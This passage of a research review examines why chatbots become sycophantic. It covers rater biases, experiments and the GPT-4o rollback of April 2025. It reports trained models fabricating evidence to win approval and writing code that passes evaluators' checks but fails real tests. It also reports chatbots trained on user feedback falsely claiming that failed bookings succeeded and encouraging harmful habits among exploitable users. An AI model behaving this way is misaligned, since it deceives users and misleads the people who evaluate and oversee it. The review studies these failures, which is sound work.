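Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a broader kind of sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms a person's actions or self-image as well as their beliefs. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

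In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum. The forum had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Each participant read a reply that sided either with or against that person. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

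In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the reply sided with the participant. Each scale went up to 7.

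| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
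| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The increases in quality ratings were about 9–15%. For the live chats, the reported confidence interval (0.27 to 0.66) implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random rating of the agreeing chatbot would exceed a random rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. The same win rate in pairwise comparisons would give a reward gap of about 0.37, more than twice the gap in the Great Wall example. This estimate is rough, because a rater who saw both replies side by side might judge them differently.

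A warm tone had no significant effect on quality ratings, so friendliness doesn't explain the result. Participants also didn't seem to notice the bias, since they described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one.

The experiments have no neutral condition, so participants may have disliked disapproval more than they liked agreement. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often read neutrality as implicit support. In the live chats, the disapproving chatbot had to criticise participants whatever they had done, so some may have been right to rate it lower. The imagined disputes are better evidence of a conflict between approval and good advice, because the critical reply in those disputes matched the forum's verdict.

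Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added an ordinary chatbot to the comparison. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one version, and 198 others to get feedback from one version on emails they had written.

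People rated the accuracy-focused version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary chatbot. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. This suggests that disagreeing with users lowers a chatbot's ratings, while extra agreement does little to raise them. The ordinary version was already agreeable, matching users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, which may have been too few to detect a small benefit.

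Naveed and Fain measured accuracy separately by repeatedly challenging the chatbots' answers to factual questions. The accuracy-focused version was right 82% of the time under this pressure, the ordinary version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. The participants, however, discussed questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. The study therefore shows that people disliked the more accurate chatbot's manner, but it does not show that they rejected its corrections of factual errors.

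### When people notice flattery

People do mark down flattery when it is obvious. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies, ranging from critical to effusive, to people describing a conflict. About 1,000 participants rated the replies and noticed the increase in sycophancy from level to level. Their trust in the chatbot and their view of its competence rose at first, then fell as the validation became excessive.

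In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that a chatbot gained trust by adopting the user's opinion if its tone was neutral. If it also paid compliments, agreeing made it seem less authentic and reduced trust.

People can trust a balanced chatbot as much as one that agrees with them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared three chatbots that people used to prepare for a discussion. Average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the person's view, and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Trust in the opposing chatbot was significantly lower than in either of the others, though its users tended to praise its reasoning.

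The preferences found in these experiments offer only limited protection against sycophancy. If raters reject gushing praise but reward agreement in a neutral tone, a reward model fitted to their choices will favour agreement in that tone. An answer can endorse a false belief without any compliments, and raters may then find the sycophancy harder to recognise.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on technical problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. Five noticed slight differences but put them down to things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. The novices nevertheless rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher on engagement, offering alternative ideas and how much they felt they had improved. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people may value disagreement more when solving a problem than when seeking support in a dispute.

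Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that many sycophancy researchers never ask people how they perceive it. The studies they reviewed usually measure whether a model changes its answer to suit the user, often using another model as the judge. They argue that sycophancy implies an attempt to win approval, so researchers who don't measure human perception should instead use a term such as "agreeableness bias".

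In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than other chatbots. People can therefore recognise strong sycophancy, but this doesn't show that they recognise the milder kind in ordinary chatbots.

The objection is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it matters less for reward models, which learn from raters' choices whether or not the raters notice flattery.

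### Why raters make these mistakes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why raters sometimes prefer pleasing answers to correct ones. Raters may skip checking an answer because it takes effort. They may treat fluent or confident writing as a sign of accuracy. A first impression may affect their judgement of everything else. They may also favour answers that support what they already believe. The experiments only partly separate these causes.

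Effort plausibly plays a role, but its effect is hard to isolate. Hosking and colleagues told the people who checked for errors to use Google or Wikipedia, and paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers. Their median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. That is little time to read a prompt and two answers, look up the facts, and check for several other kinds of error.

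Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, directly varied the effort needed to mark an answer as wrong. They asked 2,784 crowd-workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same as the other group's.

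This experiment varied how much effort it took to report an error but not to find one. In a pairwise comparison, raters choose either answer with one click, so only the effort of finding errors would lead them to favour the more pleasing answer.

There is better evidence that people use surface features to judge accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always telling right from wrong, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only a statement of how certain the model was. This difference is too small to show that long explanations made people worse at the task.

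Hosking and colleagues also found that a flaw on one criterion makes people rate an answer worse on others. They included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt, which were irrelevant but no less likely to be factually correct. Crowd-workers marked these answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, despite instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

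Beck and colleagues tested whether a source's early accuracy affects how people judge its later answers. The first three AI figures were either all correct or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how people judged the next seven. This result is about a source's reputation over time, so it doesn't contradict the finding that an impression of one answer affects every judgement about that answer.

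Raters' own beliefs are the hardest cause to isolate, because an answer that contradicts someone may also seem rude or unhelpful. A participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* gave a chatbot a low reliability rating because it had correctly diagnosed a problem that the participant didn't believe in, but one case can't show how often this happens.

Cheng and colleagues' results don't clearly support Shapira and colleagues' suspicion that people are most biased when rating answers to their own prompts. Siding with the participant raised quality ratings by 0.46 in people's own conflicts and by 0.64 and 0.90 in imagined ones. But in the imagined conflicts, participants put themselves in the user's position and read a single written reply instead of having a conversation. A direct test would randomly assign people to rate either their own conversation or a stranger's, which none of these experiments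 did.

### From crowd-workers to other raters

Most of these participants were crowd-workers, but developers may also use specialists, or raters with better pay, more time or AI assistance. Specialist knowledge should help a lot with factual questions. Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, and someone who knew those rules would probably catch many more.

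The researchers' own checks in the assertiveness experiment support the same conclusion. In answers with no style instruction, the researchers found almost five times the rate of factual errors that crowd-workers did. However, they knew what the experiment was testing, so their checks don't show how specialists would perform in routine work. Assertive wording may have misled them too, in which case the true error rate in assertive answers was higher than 24.6%. A specialist who rates answers outside their field may do no better than a crowd-worker.

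These answers also came from models available in 2023. Current chatbots make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are probably harder to find, so a rater may need more expertise now than in the original experiment.

Paying raters for accuracy may not help much on its own. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%, and accuracy didn't improve. The bonus was small and few people could win it, so a better reward might still work, but it couldn't give raters knowledge they lack.

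AI assistance can introduce its own errors. Participants in that experiment were reviewing suggestions they believed came from an AI, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more of the wrong suggestions. This is a correlation, but it held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

Expertise is less likely to remove a preference for answers that take the user's side, because a personal dispute may have no fact to look up. However, a paid specialist who reads a stranger's conversation has less reason to want the user to be right, so the results of Cheng and colleagues apply most directly to chatbot users who rate their own conversations.

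## Experiments that train models on human approval

Raters miss many errors, especially in confident answers. A model trained on their approval could learn either to be right more often or to write wrong answers that raters don't catch. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to train a model, have people judge its answers, and compare those judgments with an independent standard of correctness.

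### More approval, no more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval using two tasks. The first task used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. A model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had determined the right answer, and the other option was the wrong answer that got the most votes from them. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

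Both models had 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained Llama 2 to imitate 531 example answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder to imitate 2,148 correct programs. They then used PPO to optimise the models against three rewards:

- For the questions, a reward model fitted to 38,716 pairwise comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
- For the same questions, a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on 8,525 single answers with arguments. These people had no time limit.
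- For the programs, a rule that gave 1 to a program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 to any other.

The rule replaced human raters because there were too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

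Human evaluators then judged model answers from before and after training, covering 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written each answer. For QuALITY, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Their pay ranged from $1 for a confident wrong verdict to $9 for a confident correct one.

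Approval rose under all three rewards, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Verdicts on single answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
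| Two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, each newly approved wrong answer would raise both the approval rate and the error rate, while each newly approved correct answer would raise approval and lower the error rate. The increase in approved wrong answers, as a share of all answers, is therefore half the sum of the two changes. For the Chatbot Arena reward this is (9.4 + 7.4) / 2 = 8.4 points, which leaves 1.0 point for correct answers. For programs, the whole increase in approval came from wrong programs. With the reward fitted to single answers, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, approved correct answers fell by 4.8, and evaluators made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

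Error rates rose for 71–90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. The evaluators also didn't try less hard. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

### What the misleading answers looked like

Before training, the question-answering model's mistakes were often easy to spot because it invented irrelevant evidence or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence fitted its choice. In one wrong answer about open-access journals, it cited made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator approved the answer because of them. Other answers quoted the passage selectively or contained a faulty causal step that was hard to notice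 in an otherwise coherent argument.

After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. Many of these programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The evaluator accepted the trained model's program but rejected the other because its mistake was easy to find.

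Developers might not notice this by reading samples, since they can be fooled too. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model Wen's team trained.

### Why the reward is to blame

PPO might make answers more persuasive regardless of the reward. To test this, Wen and colleagues retrained the models with a reward for correctness alone and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved this time, so the earlier models had room to improve. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than before. The correctness reward did nothing to improve the arguments, so evaluators often found even the explanations for right answers unconvincing and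 said they were unsure.

The experiment helps separate a bias that people share from ordinary over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' study, over-optimisation eventually lowered the gold reward, but here new human judges approved more answers than before. The models had therefore learned to exploit weaknesses that the rewards shared with people, not only quirks of the rewards.

Several features of the design limit how far the result extends. Evaluators had three minutes, but most people need well over ten to read 5,000 tokens, so they had to rely on the model's argument. Even before the models were trained for approval, evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options. People with more time or knowledge might have been misled less often. The models were small even for 2024, and a current model would get far more of these questions right. Only the Chatbot Arena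 reward came from pairwise comparisons, and the reward for programs was hand-written to imitate raters. The prompts also contained no user opinions, so the models learned to argue persuasively for wrong answers rather than to agree with a user.

### Training on users' reactions

Companies can also collect a thumbs up or thumbs down from users during ordinary conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this kind of feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to play the users. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from individual answers marked good or bad and needs no pairwise comparisons.

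One experiment trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users who were designed to reward bad behaviour. Some wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and others gave a bad mark when the chatbot admitted that a booking had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged the habits, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and endorsed extreme political opinions. When only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their personality and gave harmful encouragement mainly to them. Standard tests often showed little or no increase in sycophancy.

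Williams and colleagues wrote the rules for the feedback, so their results can't show how many real users would reward such behaviour. But the 2% result does show a weakness in judging a reward by raters' average preferences. A reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so a small group's preferences can shape the answers that group receives even when most users prefer honesty.

### Training for warmth

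Ratings could also reduce accuracy indirectly, by rewarding a style that makes errors more likely. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether warmth has this effect in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 real exchanges between people and chatbots and rewrote each reply to sound warmer while keeping its content. They then trained five models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

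The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of test questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average gap was 6.8 points on plain questions, 11 when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion.

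Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop for the smallest model. Shorter replies accounted for little of the effect. When the researchers rewrote the same exchanges in a cold style and trained two of the models on them, error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also increased errors, though less consistently.

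This experiment used no ratings, so it tests only whether warmth leads to errors. The evidence that ratings favor warmth is weaker, since a warm tone had no significant effect on how highly people rated a reply in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. If raters in other settings do reward warmth, a reward model could lead to more false answers even if no rater ever preferred a false answer.

### Measuring sycophancy at each stage of training

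None of these experiments tracked sycophancy from the start of a model's training. If preferences cause sycophancy, it should be rare in base models, which have only learned to continue text, and still rare after supervised fine-tuning. But Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor eliminated this tendency.

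*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, published in October 2026, attributes part of the disagreement in later work to the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer. Whether a model changes its answer depends both on how strongly a hint pushes it and on how firmly it held that answer. Suppose a base model's log-odds favour the right answer over a wrong one by 1, and further training raises this to 5. A hint that shifts both models' log-odds by 2 towards the wrong answer changes only the base model's answer.

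The researchers therefore measured the push and the firmness separately in 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from the OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. The models in the main tests had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. These sentences varied in who made the claim and how confidently.

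Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's claim shifted its answers more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. The study compared ten such pairs of sentences in each base model and its released descendants, across all four datasets, and the order within the pair was the same in 196 of 200 cases. Later training made the models' answers about two to twenty times firmer, measured in log-odds, so hints in the prompt changed them less often.

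Calling this deference may overstate what base models do, because much of the effect is a response to seeing the letter. Mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", produced between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion added only about 1 to the log-odds beyond the effect of a mention. Later training raised this addition to between 2 and 4 in the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, but hardly changed it in the Llama-3.1 family.

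The results were very different when the user objected after the model had answered. In response to "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models dropped at most about 20% of their correct answers, except for Qwen2.5 on the answers it held least firmly. Released models dropped more than half of their least firmly held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. When the user's second message named a wrong answer instead, models trained beyond the base stage switched to it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question.

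The researchers conclude that models learn to defer to a claim in the prompt during pretraining, and to give way to an objection during later training. The Llama-3.1 base model is a partial exception, since it switched about half of its answers when the user named an alternative, however firmly it held them. The OLMo-2 base model is missing from this part of the study because it stopped answering with a letter. Every measurement is based on a single-letter answer, so the results don't cover models that reason before they answer.

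### Why other studies disagree

Some of the conflict comes from using "sycophancy" to describe different behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) altered separate patterns in a model's internal activity and could increase either its agreement with false claims or its flattery without increasing the other.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such a pattern much earlier in training. They had versions of OLMo-3 write about a character who was or wasn't sycophantic, and took the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two cases. A usable pattern existed after 0.22% of pretraining, and adding it to the finished chatbot still made the chatbot more sycophantic. So the model learned very early to represent a sycophantic character, as it would need to do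 to predict fiction and dialogue, but this doesn't show that the base model behaves sycophantically without being asked to.

Another apparent conflict probably comes from a misreading. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 gave up 40.7% and 51.7% of their correct answers when challenged. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites these as figures for base models. But Genadi and colleagues use "base" to mean a model whose activity they haven't altered, and the replies they quote, such as "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", read like those of a model already trained as a chatbot.

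The disagreement with Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, is harder to resolve. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's guess, an irrelevant argument and a fake earlier answer from the model. In four of five model families, the base model switched from a correct answer to the suggested wrong one at most 4% as often as the chat version. Llama-3.1's base model switched 11 times, and its chat version about 5,950 times. Qwen2.5 was the exception, and Gupta and colleagues note that its pretraining data included text written by earlier chat models.

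In four of these families, the 13-checkpoint study found that later training made models change their answers less often in response to a hint. The reason for this conflict is unclear. Gupta and colleagues used a wider range of cues and gave base models the same prompts as chat models, which may not suit a model that has only learned to continue text. Their measurements of internal activity fit the 13-checkpoint study better. Of the six cues they compared this way, only a user's guess left a clear trace in the base models.

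### Separating imitation from preference training

When developers publish a checkpoint from each training stage, researchers can see whether a behaviour first appears after supervised fine-tuning or after preference training. In OLMo-2, Gupta and colleagues found that misleading cues changed 5.3% of correct answers in the base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Yang and colleagues also found that most of the sycophancy in three other open models was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

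Preference training has different effects in different models. In the 13-checkpoint study, it made OLMo-2 more likely to give way to an objection but made Tülu-3 less likely to. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 factual questions to OLMo-3 and challenged its correct answers in 11 ways. The model gave up 12% of those answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training with DPO.

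Comparing checkpoints can't show what in the preference data caused the increase, so Blank and colleagues retrained the model themselves. In about half of OLMo-3's preference data, Qwen3-32B had written every chosen answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B had written every rejected one. Training on this half alone gave a rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same both times, so the labels must have caused the difference.

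Yet the chosen answers were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. A language model classified 5.9% of chosen and 6.4% of rejected answers in the full dataset as endorsing the user's view. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, or log-odds of about −2.1. By Shapira and colleagues' account, a bias in that direction should have made the model less sycophantic.

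The Bradley-Terry formula suggests how this can happen. Let C be the model that writes every chosen answer and R the one that writes every rejected answer, and let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be their probabilities of writing an answer y. Given two answers, y₁ and y₂, the log-odds that C wrote y₁ and R wrote y₂, and not the other way round, are

log[p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁)] − log[p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂)].

This is a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward for an answer y is log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)], where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that C and R write y. Training on these labels rewards whatever C is more likely to write than R, whether or not anyone wanted it. Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model also became more likely to give them up, even though the data contained no clear examples of this.

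Blank and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of models writing the answers. The log ratio of the two writers' rates of giving up correct answers explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Six other methods that learn from chosen and rejected answers had at least as large an effect as DPO, but imitating only the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious answer pairs didn't reduce the effect, so it seems to come from small contributions across the data.

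This may also explain why Tülu-3 behaves differently. A GPT judge had picked the chosen and rejected answers in its preference data from a varied pool of models, and DPO on those answers slightly reduced how often the model gave way. When Blank and colleagues replaced them with answers from the large and small Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the rate.

### How much of this is due to ratings

These results show that sycophancy does not come from human ratings alone. Models can become sycophantic by imitating examples, before anyone trains them on preferences. Ratings may still have an indirect effect at that stage if chatbots trained on preferences wrote the examples.

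The effects of preference training in OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 are also weak evidence about human raters, because models wrote the answers and either a GPT judge or a fixed rule chose between them. OLMo-3 became more sycophantic even though no rater favored agreement. When sycophancy rises during preference training, raters' tastes may not be the cause, and developers may need to check which models wrote the answers.

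The main evidence against ratings themselves is Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which rewarding correctness instead of approval removed most of the effect. This is good evidence that training on approval can make a model's mistakes more convincing. The closest evidence that it can also make a model more likely to agree with users is that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but nobody trained a second version on correctness for comparison.

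## Deployed systems tuned or ranked by user votes

Companies that run chatbots can collect votes from far more people than any experiment could recruit. They use these votes to train new versions, choose which to release, and advertise their models. But a company usually changes several things in each update, and it rarely publishes a comparison with a version trained without the votes. Deployments are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong at full scale, but weaker evidence of what caused it.

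### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the chatbot constantly flattered them. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

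OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025 and gave more detail about the training.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. Some concern whether answers are correct, safe or helpful, and others concern whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

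Changes that look harmless on their own can add up, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, and the main reward scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement. At β = 10, the optimal policy agrees only 1% of the time. Now suppose a reward from user votes shifts the gap by 0.2 towards agreement, and a second change does the same. With either change alone, corrections still score 0.1 higher, and the optimal policy agrees 8% of the time. With both, agreement scores 0.1 higher, and the optimal policy agrees 40% of the time. A team that tested each change separately could easily miss the combined effect.

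### Why OpenAI released the update

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction. It later said this was the wrong decision.

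Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers built many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in over-the-top language. Employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

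The A/B tests were badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI uses them to measure thumbs votes, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use ChatGPT. The new reward also measured users' approval, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on both the reward and the tests.

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may help if people tire of flattery, but HH also did better on daily return, which covers a longer period than a single vote. People may keep returning to a chatbot because it agrees with them, so a measure of satisfaction over weeks or months could still reward pleasing answers over correct ones.

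The public complaints don't show that most users disliked HH either, because they came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may have had different tastes from the people in the A/B tests. The expert testers had a better reason for concern, because they judged the model against OpenAI's written rules for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good.

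### Thumbs votes and pairwise comparisons

A thumbs vote concerns one answer, while a pairwise comparison concerns two. A simple model of a thumbs vote is

P(thumbs up) = σ(r(answer) − t),

where t is how good an answer must be before this user is as likely to approve of it as not. A generous user has a low t and a harsh user has a high one. In a pairwise comparison, the same user judges both answers, so t cancels out. With thumbs votes it doesn't, and an answer can look good because a generous user happened to see it. Users also decide whether to vote at all, so the votes may come mostly from people who are unusually pleased or annoyed.

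A bias that users share affects thumbs votes and pairwise votes in the same way. If agreeing with the user adds 0.5 to an answer's reward r, it adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a thumbs up and to the log-odds of beating an otherwise equal answer. Thumbs votes can therefore reward agreement just as pairwise votes can. Results that depend on comparing answers, such as the link between Bradley-Terry rewards and Borda count, do not apply to thumbs votes.

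Thumbs votes may also make factual errors harder to catch. In the Great Wall example, a rater who sees both answers learns that one disputes the belief, but a user who sees only the agreeing answer gets no such warning. OpenAI's accounts include no test of this, but it is a reason not to assume that pairwise comparisons would have done equally badly.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on pairwise comparisons too. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that a shift towards training on user feedback helped make the model sycophantic. Their Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted in full in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method called "local user preference optimization" inside the company. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the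 model on a distilled version of their choices.

People who worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that early versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet one of these versions did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously in Chatbot Arena. This resembles Wen and colleagues' finding that training can raise approval without raising correctness, but the evidence is much less precise because the reporters give no scores. A model can also become more useful for drafting an email without getting better at science.

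### How much the votes contributed

A direct test would train the April update twice, with and without the thumbs reward, and compare how often each version was sycophantic. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either account. It has said publicly only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from OpenAI's teams, who examined what went into HH and decided that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

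The thumbs reward can't explain all of the sycophancy, because the problem began before the April update. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. That version's sycophancy could still have come from votes, since OpenAI was already training on pairwise comparisons. It could also have come from the example answers, some written by existing models, that OpenAI's models imitate before reinforcement learning.

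It is unclear how new the use of thumbs votes was. OpenAI described them in its first account as a normal part of its training, and in its second described an additional reward based on them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never used such a reward before, and called including thumbs-up data at all "risky". Both accounts could be right if OpenAI had previously used the votes in some other way.

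OpenAI also had an interest in how people understood the failure, because a badly chosen weight is easier to fix than a business incentive to increase ChatGPT use. But its admission that it overrode its expert testers is more credible because it is embarrassing, and the newspaper interviews support it.

The evidence on harm to users has a similar gap. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Without a comparison group, these cases can't show how many crises would have happened anyway, or whether training on votes made them more likely. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (October 2026) reported that eight US states had sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs. The states have yet to prove these allegations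 in court.

### Ranking whole models by votes

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, is a public website where a user asks a question and two anonymous models answer it. The user votes for the better answer and then finds out which models wrote them. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, but gives a score to each model instead of each answer:

log-odds that the left model wins = s(left) − s(right).

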